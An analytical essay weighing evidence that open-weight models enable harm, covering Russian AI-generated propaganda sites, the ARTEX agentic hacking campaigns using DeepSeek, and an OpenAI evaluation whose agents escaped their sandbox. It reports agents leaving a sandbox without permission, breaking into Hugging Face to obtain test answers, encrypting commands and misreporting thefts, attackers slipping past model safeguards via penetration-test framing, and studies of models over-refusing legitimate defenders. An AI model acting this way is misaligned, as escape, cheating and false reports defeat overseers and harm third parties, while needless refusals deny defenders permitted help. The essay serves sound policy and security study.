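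Storm-1516 remains active. In the first half of 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard counted 421 fabricated items that Russian campaigns had passed off as the work of real news organisations, up from 44 a year earlier. Adevărul's *Rusia imită publicații occidentale pentru a răspândi știri false* reports that Storm-1516 and another campaign, Matryoshka, made most of them. In November, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported that Storm-1516 had spread false claims about three US Senate candidates. The switch to Llama does not explain the increase NewsGuard found well, because the network already had its private model in early 2025, when the count was 44, and Matryoshka's contribution is mostly video.

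### A defeated safeguard or unread articles?

On one reading, CopyCop used open weights to get around a safeguard that had been working. Dougan found commercial models frustrating, and the GRU reportedly paid for a replacement, which suggests the safeguard was a real obstacle. Since the switch, no AI company has been able to cut the network off.

But the safeguard may not have been working well. There is no public evidence that it had stopped CopyCop, and the Iranian operation shows that a propagandist can last a long time on ChatGPT. Without open weights, the GRU could have turned to closed models from Russian companies such as Yandex and Sber, which probably wouldn't have banned it. Dougan evidently thought the alternatives were worse, so Llama probably did help. It seems to have helped by making the operation more secure and convenient, since nothing suggests that the network had been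 short of text.

The other reading is that the switch changed little because hardly anyone read the articles. This fits the evidence better, particularly the lack of amplification in 2024, the 29 American sites with no visible audience and the success of rivals who stayed on ChatGPT. But it underrates how the articles give an invented newspaper a history, so that a reader who follows a link to a fabricated scandal finds what looks like a functioning news site. The articles can do this even if nobody reads them, although a closed model or a few hired writers could have supplied enough of them.

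On current evidence, CopyCop is a reason to think that open weights add something to influence operations, but only a weak reason to think that they add more than a little. The case is almost the reverse of the refrigeration attacks, where the damage was clear but the model was unknown. Influence operations could cause much greater harm. Romania cancelled a presidential election in December 2024 over fears of Russian interference, though Recorded Future does not attribute that interference to CopyCop. If investigators ever link such an event to a network like this one, they will still have to show that the mass-produced text mattered and that a ban would have stopped it.

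The main reason to keep the question open is that some of the content is meant for machines. Dougan said in January 2025 that he wanted to influence what AI models learn, and the leaked Russian documents describe a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at search engines and chatbots in Germany. A site with no audience on social media could still affect a chatbot's answers. The volume of text may matter a great deal for this purpose, and an operator with a private model can produce it without anyone's permission. Researchers could test for the effect by asking chatbots about stories that appear only on CopyCop's sites, then repeating the questions after the sites close.

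## The ARTEX intrusions of 2026 and DeepSeek's models

Researchers know fairly well how CopyCop accessed its model, but they have found little sign that the model improved its results. In the hacking campaigns of autumn 2026, by contrast, investigators documented stolen data, recovered attackers' settings and transcripts, and found that the main model came from DeepSeek. But public accounts don't establish whether the attackers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines or used them as a paid service. If they used the service, publishing the weights may have had nothing to do with the attacks.

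### A framework that works with any model

ARTEX is an agent framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. A Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn-27 published the code on GitHub in July 2026. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, which gives a language model tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner. ARTEX has no model of its own, but it can connect to models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or to any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

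The operator chooses a target and a goal. ARTEX divides the goal into smaller objectives, and separate agents plan the work, carry it out and report back, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). Operators differ in how much they do after that. The security company Check Point studied one cryptocurrency campaign in which the agents produced 400,791 messages without further instruction, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). In other campaigns, a person stepped in at every important decision.

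Microsoft found that ARTEX uses common, existing tools and techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). ARTEX's default settings do nothing to hide it, so its rapid bursts of requests stand out in a victim's logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may be quieter.

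### Attempts, break-ins and confirmed damage

Most of the public evidence comes from three campaigns. News reports often mix up how many organisations the attackers tried to enter, how many they entered, and how many suffered known damage.

| Campaign in 2026 | Targets or attempts | Reported successes | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, late September to early October | At least nine banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen | How many institutions the attacker breached |
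| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October | Over 2,250 customers' cloud accounts | Data stolen from some customers | How many of those accounts the attackers entered |
| Vapor Panda, from October 17 | Over 200 organisations | About 140 compromised, with further activity confirmed at nine | How much the attackers did at the other 131 or so |

At least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks or been named in local media as targets by early October, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). That count may include banks that lost no data. Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected about 25,000 customers, and Kookmin Bank reported 119. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) adds 40,000 people at Yegaram Savings Bank, which brings the total to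 about 65,000, close to the FBI's figure of 67,000.

The American security company CrowdStrike linked these attacks to two servers where the attacker had left folders open to the internet. The folders held ARTEX settings and AI session histories. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and thought the attacker was probably one person. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) notes that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remain unconfirmed.

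The figure for ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, is the easiest to misread. Microsoft blamed the October compromise of ConnectWise's backup service on Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas within a cloud service). Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a much weaker source, says Microsoft reported that the group *tried to sign in* to that many.

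Both versions could be true, because a breach at a supplier may open a route to 2,250 customers, and the attackers may try them all but get into only some. They did get into some, since Microsoft said they had stolen data from customers' cloud systems, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. But there is no public count, so 2,250 is an upper limit on the number of victims through this route, not an estimate.

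Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group it has tracked since 2021. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the group attacked "more than 200 distinct organizations worldwide" in at least 14 countries over 11 days. A single installation of ARTEX directed all the attacks, whose targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

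CrowdStrike gave the figure of 140 compromises to the trade publication CyberScoop. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that roughly 70% of the targets were either confirmed compromises or showed signs of a successful intrusion that CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence. In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed that at nine organisations the group had gone further after breaking in, for example by installing a backdoor, a hidden program that lets attackers return. The figure of 140 is a fair guide to how widely the group got in, but the nine confirmed cases are a firmer basis for claims about damage, although the true number of such cases could well be higher.

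The Vapor Panda campaign meets the standard for a verified harm because there is public evidence of the intrusions, the group behind them and the main model they used. Nearly all of that evidence comes from one company that sells protection against such attacks, and outsiders can't inspect most of the underlying material. The losses in the South Korean case are better supported because the banks reported them, but the attacker remains unnamed.

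### Why attackers chose DeepSeek

On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned companies about ARTEX and said which models it had found on attacker-controlled systems. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) lists the FBI's three reasons for this: the models' balance of capabilities, their relatively low cost and their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". The third reason means that the models would help with an attack if the user described it as an authorised test.

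Check Point's researchers found a similar pattern in ten ARTEX installations whose owners had accidentally left the whole database open. DeepSeek Flash models appeared most often, and American models appeared on three. The sample is small, and attackers who leave a database open are probably not the most careful ones, so these counts are not a reliable measure of market share.

None of the FBI's three reasons requires open weights. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and sold access to the same Flash models at the same price, with the same weak refusals, attackers would have had the same reasons to choose them. The attackers also seem to have had few safeguards to remove. The alert grouped DeepSeek with other "open-source or Chinese-origin" models, including the American model Grok. That grouping may help someone search a network for signs of an attack, but it can't show whether openness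 mattered.

Check Point's data give a rough idea of what it cost to use the models. One operator used two ARTEX consoles for about two weeks to attack shops that sell unofficial signing services for iPhone apps. The agents stole more than 300 signing certificates, three of which passed every check the agents ran. The attacks used about 36 billion tokens, which would have cost $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's official prices, or 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the 1.4 billion input tokens that ARTEX's planning agents used in one Vapor Panda intrusion would have cost about $27 to $58.

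A state espionage service would hardly notice such a sum, but it could affect whether a lone criminal attacks one target or fifty. Open weights may have helped keep the price down, because other companies can host the same model and charge less than its developer. How much they helped is unknown, and some closed models are also cheap.

The evidence on refusals is more direct, though it concerns only one operator. Check Point saw guardrails interrupt this person's work only when they were using Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5. Those refusals hindered the operator, but switching to more permissive Chinese models was enough to get around them. The lack of interruptions with the other American models in the sample suggests that they were less of an obstacle, unless attackers had barely used them.

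### Whose copy of DeepSeek did they use?

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and also sells access to them. An attacker can therefore run a private copy, rent the model from another company that hosts it, or send requests to DeepSeek. No public source establishes which of these the attackers did in the Vapor Panda, ConnectWise or South Korean campaigns.

The evidence is mixed on whether Vapor Panda ran its language models privately or used paid services. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have cut its costs by running models in its own computing environment, but presents this only as a possibility. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) says the group mostly used DeepSeek "along with a second commercial LLM", which sounds more like paid services, although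 a commercial model can also run privately. Check Point's cost estimate used DeepSeek's official prices to value the tokens, which doesn't show that the operator paid DeepSeek.

The clearest evidence about access comes from a different set of attacks, which Amazon observed. From October 3 to November 5, ARTEX agents searched for badly protected AI applications and stole their API keys, the codes a model provider uses to identify which customer to bill. The attackers pooled the keys and used them to pay for more AI work, including the search for more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon learned of this because some of the agents sent requests to decoy servers that imitated services for reaching language models. The requests contained the agents' records of earlier work. The attackers were evidently using hosted models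 at other people's expense, and the stolen keys could have paid for either open or closed models.

Hosted access is also cheaper, at least for criminals. If the certificate thief's 36 billion tokens were spread evenly over two weeks, the model had to process about 30,000 a second. Renting a server with eight suitable chips for those two weeks, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $5,400. That is several times Check Point's estimate for DeepSeek's service, and one server might not have kept up. Saving money is therefore an unconvincing reason for Vapor Panda to have run its own copy. Secrecy would be a better one, since a state group may not want any company to hold a record of its targets. The South Korean security company Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, had used or experimented with private models.

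The uncertainty about access limits how much of the harm anyone can attribute to open weights. The chance that the attack depended on open weights is the chance that an attacker used DeepSeek's model outside the company's own service, multiplied by the chance that, in such a case, the attack would not have happened if only closed services had been available. If the first chance is 40% and the second is 50%, the result is 20%. Even if closed services would have been useless to the attacker, making the second chance 100%, the result would rise only to 40%.

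*d* is probably low for attackers like these. If DeepSeek had not published its weights, it could still have sold the attackers access to the same model, which for most purposes would replace a private copy better than any American model would. *d* would be higher for an attacker who needed secrecy or whom DeepSeek would have banned.

The calculation leaves out some indirect effects of openness, including any influence on price. It also leaves out that customers have less to fear from an account ban when they know they can move to a private copy. But there is no public sign that DeepSeek banned any of these attackers or that any of them needed a private copy as a fallback.

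Investigators could probably answer the access question from evidence they already have. ARTEX needs the model's address to send it requests, so the databases Check Point copied and the settings CrowdStrike recovered should contain that address. An address belonging to DeepSeek would nearly settle the question for that installation. A private address would be weaker evidence, since it could lead to a relay that passes requests to a paid service. DeepSeek could also search its records for the times and targets CrowdStrike has published.

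### What the speed figures measure

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, told CyberScoop that hackers working by hand typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That ratio of at least 37 compares the rate of commands and doesn't measure the extra harm.

The number of commands that agents run is a poor measure of what an attack achieved, because agents repeat themselves, try things that fail and run checks that an experienced person would skip. In the cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point reported, the agents pursued 292 objectives and recorded 230 findings, some of them serious security flaws, but the attacker made no money. When a website returned the word "success", some agents reported that they had stolen cryptocurrency, although the attacker's wallet was empty.

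Hand-typed commands are also a poor baseline because attackers have long used scripts to scan networks and guess passwords at high speed. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in one Storm-0940 operation, at up to 2,900 a minute, a rate a simple program can reach without AI. An agent's advantage over a script is that it can read an unexpected result and choose the next step without waiting for a person. A fair test would compare how long attackers with and without the agent take to reach the same goal in similar networks.

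Microsoft has published how long some of the intrusions took. Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, roughly the powers of an administrator, in under three hours. In another case, an agent went from searching GitHub for exposed passwords and keys to taking data from a cloud store in five minutes. These times are impressive, but Microsoft seems to have selected notable cases, and there are no matching figures for the same groups working without ARTEX.

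The speed may not be unique to ARTEX or DeepSeek either. Meyers told SiliconANGLE that an agent working for a group called Vault Panda issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, a similar rate. If any capable model can work at this pace, the 37-fold ratio measures the effect of AI agents in general, and none of it is due to open weights.

Counts of attacks over time have a different weakness, which is that they can rise without any increase in harm. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. But an attack counts as agentic if the attackers used an agent, so a group that switches from manual work to ARTEX raises the count even if it has the same number of victims. CrowdStrike's analysts had also just learned what ARTEX looks like, so they may have recognised attacks in October that they would have missed in August.

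The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported that attacks more than doubled. Under the formula for the probability of necessity, a doubling would mean that half of the later attacks were attributable to AI. But TeamT5's comparison has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the same period. One of those changes may be a growing supply of known security flaws. CrowdStrike's researchers think AI models are contributing to that growth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*.

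An invented example shows how much a control group could matter. Suppose groups that adopted AI agents went from 20 attacks a month to 50. Without a comparison, 60% of their later attacks would seem to depend on the agents. But if similar groups without agents went from 20 to 40 over the same months, the adopters would have been expected to reach 40 anyway. Only the other 10 attacks, or 20%, would then seem to depend on the agents. This comparison could still be distorted by confounding, but it would be far better than only counting the adopters' attacks before and after.

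### Old keys, weak passwords and experienced operators

In one intrusion, a Vapor Panda operator gave the agent a 2022 file containing authentication keys for a Greek government body's mail server. The organisation had probably never replaced the keys. The agent used them to read mailboxes and found settings for a private network connection in one user's sent mail. It combined these with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak, to reach the internal network. CrowdStrike did not name the organisation, but Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects the intrusion to the Greek foreign ministry. The head of the national cybersecurity authority had confirmed an attack on the ministry by a known Chinese group.

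Several things were necessary for this intrusion to happen as it did. Replacing the old keys would have blocked that way in, and without the leaked files, the operator would have had nothing to give the agent. An established espionage group could presumably collect those files more easily than a newcomer. The model seems the easiest of these to replace, because an experienced hacker with the same keys could have read the same mailboxes, though more slowly.

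Many other attacks with ARTEX also relied on weak or known passwords and on accounts without two-factor authentication, according to UA.News. Poor security and cheap AI can both be necessary for the same attack, so these weaknesses don't show that poor security is the real cause and AI a distraction, as some people conclude. Many organisations have had weak passwords for decades without being attacked, partly because nobody had time to try them all. An agent that can try hundreds of organisations at once makes weak passwords more dangerous.

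Meyers likewise told Korean reporters that AI mainly increases the speed and scale of existing methods, and that Vapor Panda, which was already sophisticated, could now pursue hundreds of organisations at the same time. The group had not used AI tools before, as far as CrowdStrike knows, and its targets widened to include drug and semiconductor companies. In Murray and colleagues' terms, the increase in scale is volume uplift. The best evidence that AI made a difference is therefore the number of targets, rather than any single intrusion such as the Greek one.

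State support was not essential in South Korea, where the attacker seems to have worked alone and still obtained tens of thousands of people's data. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise run complex operations. But the cryptocurrency thief had the same framework and ended up with nothing, so a free framework and a cheap model were evidently not enough by themselves. The two attackers' results may have differed because of skill, targets or luck.

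Attackers could replace ARTEX too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used DeepSeek with another framework, Hermes Agent. DeepSeek found targets and started attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from flaws that the attacker exploited by hand. The Russian security company Kaspersky found a third framework, CyberStrikeAI, in attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security reports that people broke in by hand there too, and the agent took over only afterwards. The agent then took three to four days to gain control of the main administrator accounts.

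Withholding DeepSeek's weights would have prevented only private copies and copies on other companies' servers. The other causes would have remained: the old keys, the weak passwords, the stolen files, the framework and probably DeepSeek's paid service.

### Claude in the same period

According to Freedom Bunker, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that all AI attacks were coming from Chinese models. He was wrong, since attackers had used American closed models for similar work over the previous year, and one did so in the South Korean campaign.

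The South Korean attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and how to find the relevant groups on Telegram. The attacker also asked it to write a CV for a security researcher, which is how CrowdStrike found personal details that are probably the attacker's. These requests don't show that Claude helped with the break-ins. Nor do the headlines that mention "Claude tools", because Claude Code can run other companies' models, and the attacker used it with Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. There was also a file of instructions for penetration testing in Claude Code, but it doesn't show whether Claude itself ever followed them.

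Two earlier cases are better evidence that a closed model could have done the work. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) describes both, drawing on a Check Point report. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and reached 400 million records. Claude Code produced and ran about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised computers, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data. In the other case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese-linked espionage group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

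So a determined attacker could replace DeepSeek with a closed American model, but with more trouble. In Mexico, the attacker faced repeated questions from Claude and requests for proof of authorisation before finding ways around its safeguards. The espionage group had to pretend its operation was legitimate security work. Anthropic could also see what was happening on its service and later publish an account. The operator who gave up on Opus 5.5 evidently decided it was not worth the trouble when a permissive model was available for a few cents.

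The campaign that used Claude involved 30 organisations and the one that used DeepSeek involved 200, but weaker safeguards may not explain the difference. More than a year separates the two campaigns, during which models improved and ARTEX appeared, and the groups may have had different aims. A better comparison would give both models the same framework and practice targets, then count how much work each one completed and how often it refused. That would measure how much DeepSeek's weaker refusals help attackers. Measuring how much its open weights help them would require comparing a private copy with DeepSeek's own service.

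### ARTEX after its author withdrew it

Autumn-27 removed the ARTEX code from GitHub on October 8, after reports of abuse, and denied any part in the attacks. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. The group may have downloaded the code before its removal, but it could easily have found a copy afterwards. According to Freedom Bunker, researchers at the software company Datadog found that other GitHub users had already made more than 12,000 copies. By late November, the security company Infrawatch had found over 130 variants. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, now sells a commercial version of ARTEX, which it says began as one of its engineers' personal projects. Microsoft does not connect ThreatBook to the attacks.

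By then state groups had adopted it too. Microsoft's November list of users includes Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on American telephone companies, and two North Korean groups. The number of visible installations is a less reliable sign of how far the attacks have spread. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 ARTEX consoles open to the internet in early November. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) explains that about 650 of them were in two blocks of identical machines. That leaves about 815 that look separate. Some of these belong to people testing systems with permission, and an unknown number of attackers hide their consoles.

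Open weights cannot be recalled either, but what got out in this case was a framework, which a rule about model weights would not have covered. A framework is also easier to keep in use than a large model, because it is a small program that runs on an ordinary server and works with whichever model is cheapest, open or closed. Large weights need expensive hardware or a company willing to host them.

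How the attackers access DeepSeek's models also determines which response would work now. If most of them depend on DeepSeek's service, the company could hamper them within days by improving its refusals and closing accounts, without changing the published weights. American officials could press for that without restricting anyone's open release. If the attackers run private copies, changes to the service will not affect them, and DeepSeek can affect them only through its decisions about future models.

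## The Hugging Face breach: a closed model attacked and an open one helped the defence

The ARTEX attackers relied mostly on Chinese open-weight models. Three months earlier, closed models from OpenAI had broken into another company, and a Chinese open-weight model helped that company work out what OpenAI's models had done.

### A hacking test that reached a real company

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, AI agents try to exploit software flaws from inside a sandbox, a sealed environment without direct internet access. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers face.

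OpenAI's technical report describes how, from July 8, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the program that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into its systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. No person had told them to attack anyone. Two models were involved. OpenAI sells one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other, a research prototype it never meant to release, carried out most of the attack.

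Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. To find out what the agents had touched, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because attack commands look much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the attack data or credentials left the company's systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline from the company, which adds that GLM-5.2 helped it decipher commands the agents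 had encrypted.

This harm is verified and much better documented than the ARTEX intrusions, because both the victim and the developer had records and published what they found. The known damage was moderate. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that millions of people download from it, and such tampering could have caused far more damage.

### The same standard for closed development

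The breach, like a single ARTEX intrusion, can disprove the claim that a practice never causes serious harm, but not the claim that it does more good than harm. If one verified harm were enough to condemn open release, the breach would be enough to condemn closed development. Few critics of open weights would accept that conclusion, and they would be right to reject it.

A harm also counts against keeping models closed only if it comes from something specific to closed models. This one mostly did not, because the agents escaped during a test with reduced safeguards, and developers of open-weight models run such tests too before they publish. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that the incident does not show that ordinary hosted access caused the intrusion, or that publishing the weights would have prevented it. Secrecy may have contributed, since outsiders did not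 know about the warning signs inside OpenAI, but a developer that plans to publish its weights usually keeps its internal tests private too.

The breach therefore counts mainly against how OpenAI tested a dangerous model. Anyone who accepts this reasoning must also apply it to DeepSeek, whose low prices and weak refusals helped attackers but did not depend on open weights.

Open release could still make this type of accident more common, since anyone with the weights of a capable model can run it as an agent without safeguards or a security team. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The breach doesn't provide that evidence, because no open-weight model took part in the attack.

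### Could OpenAI do what an open developer could not?

Defenders of closed development can reply that OpenAI was able to investigate the incident, change the model and answer for what happened. Each of these claims is partly right.

OpenAI learned from its records of the agents' actions and written reasoning that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Impossible tasks had evidently pushed the agents towards cheating. Outsiders could check some of this. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). After an attack with a private copy of a model, investigators might have no such records to examine.

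But records are useful only if somebody acts on them. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

OpenAI also shut down the prototype and locked away its weights within days. The prototype was unreleased, and an open developer could do the same with an unreleased model. Keeping models closed makes more difference for those already in use, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI can add instructions and monitoring to every customer's session. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier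 level. OpenAI ran these experiments itself after the event, but if the result is even roughly right, the protection is substantial, and anyone running a private copy could leave it out.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans proceedings against Anthropic as well as OpenAI, because Anthropic's Claude also attacked outside organisations during tests. The EU's AI Act has a research exemption, so it may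 not cover such tests.

No court has ruled on any of this yet. The matter ended between the two companies when Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme for trusted security users. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* notes that this leaves open who pays next time. Developers of open-weight models can also be identified, and California could try to sue Meta over Llama. Someone who misuses a private copy is the hardest to hold to account, and a court would then have to decide how much responsibility the developer should bear for a stranger's conduct.

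The reply is best understood as a claim about how often a harm will recur. Suppose a flaw in a model leads to one incident a month. If a closed model's developer fixes the flaw after a month, there will be one incident, but if flawed copies of an open model stay in use for two years, there will be 24. That would justify giving a closed-model harm less weight in a forecast, but not leaving it out. The lower weight also depends on the developer fixing the problem. California's attorney general called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

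### What GLM-5.2 added

A benefit needs the same scrutiny as a harm. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have gone through the log more slowly, used another open-weight model or asked a closed provider for an exemption. The estimate that the model saved days comes from Hugging Face itself. Help Net Security goes too far in saying that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch, since Hugging Face had already detected the attack by other means. Commey says that measuring GLM-5.2's contribution would require matched trials, in which teams respond to similar incidents with different models.

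GLM-5.2 was useful for two reasons, and only the first clearly required open weights. The company could run the model in-house, which kept the credentials inside the company. The model also complied with the requests, but that was a result of its refusal training, and a closed model with looser refusals could have complied too. The FBI later cited the same leniency as a reason attackers chose DeepSeek.

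Closed developers have since made access easier for defenders. Anthropic now has a verification programme whose first tier covers incident response and malware analysis. For a company that enrols before an attack, the marginal benefit of an open model may be limited to privacy and cost. The benefit will be larger for a small organisation that never applied, or one that finds during an attack that its exemption doesn't cover what it needs. Hugging Face recommends having a vetted model ready to run in-house, and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

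### Counting attacks that did not happen

A theft has a victim who can report it, but if a programmer uses an open model to find and fix a flaw, nobody can tell whether a criminal would have exploited it.

Suppose defenders use an open-weight model to repair 200 flaws, each of which had a 1% chance of leading to an attack. On average, they have prevented two attacks, but no one can tell which two. If a closed model would have found 150 of the same flaws, the open weights account for only the other 50 repairs, or half an attack on average. This calculation requires the chance of exploitation and the number of flaws a closed model would have found, and researchers seldom know either.

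Private copies make the problem worse because the developer can see neither their defensive use nor their misuse. The public record probably understates both, but it may understate defensive use less, because a company that profits from open models has reason to publicise a successful defence, while a criminal has no reason to publicise misuse.

Beyond this case, the best measurements are of how often models refuse defenders' requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Across the three models, the refusal rate reached 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points before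 an attack). The models more often refused students who explained that they had permission, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

These figures show that Hugging Face's experience was not an isolated case. They are weaker evidence for open weights, because the gap between the two closed models was more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Llama. How often a model refuses seems to depend more on its developer's choices than on whether the weights are public. The models also date from 2024, and the study counted vague answers as refusals. Nor is a refusal necessarily final, since a student can rephrase the question.

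There is less evidence about what defenders achieve with open models. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, mentions a similar experience on the writer's own team. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) says the most credible near-term role for open-weight models is handling parts of a larger process, such as sorting possible flaws, drafting repairs and examining private code that a company can't send outside. The savings may be smaller than they appear, because a cheap model that raises many false alarms gives people more to check.

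Closed models help defenders too, and those benefits belong in the comparison. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's most advanced models off the market. Security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, objected that this hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The episode also suggests that open weights have an advantage for defenders, who can keep using a copy they have downloaded even though a government or developer can cut off their access to a closed model overnight.

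### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, technology companies published the open letter against restrictions on open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by the time Amodei answered on July 27. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

In the text on Microsoft's website, the signatories support their claim about cyber defence by arguing that many teams working with open models will find and fix more flaws. They add that closed models are "not inherently safe", because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and because relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter does not mention the breach, but Nvidia mentioned it when launching an alliance for open security tools on the day of Amodei's reply.

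Amodei argued on Anthropic's website that the proposed ban would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also questioned the claim that broad access favours defenders: "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true."

The signatories and Amodei could both be right. A hospital may need an open model to defend itself, as the signatories say, while releasing that model helps attackers even more, as Amodei fears. The Hugging Face case supports the first point but has almost no bearing on the second, because it shows what one defender gained from an open model, not what attackers gained from the same model. It has no bearing on biology, Amodei's main example.

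Even within cybersecurity, evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is mixed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage in the short term, and notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend in live contests and found the two sides nearly even when defenders also had to keep their systems running. But real organisations often take far longer to install fixes than contestants do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the question open, and notes that attackers can make do with tools that are too unreliable for defenders in critical sectors.

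Commey's model shows why the answer depends on what each group could get without the release. If a group takes an average of 1/λ years to find a substitute, the share still without one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Commey assumes, for illustration, averages of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 for defenders. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so a release would newly equip a larger share of the defenders. It would also newly equip nearly all the opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model. The four release policies in Commey's model range from controlled access to releasing the weights with minimal restrictions. Any of them can come out best, depending on the values chosen for these and other quantities, the most important of which nobody has measured.

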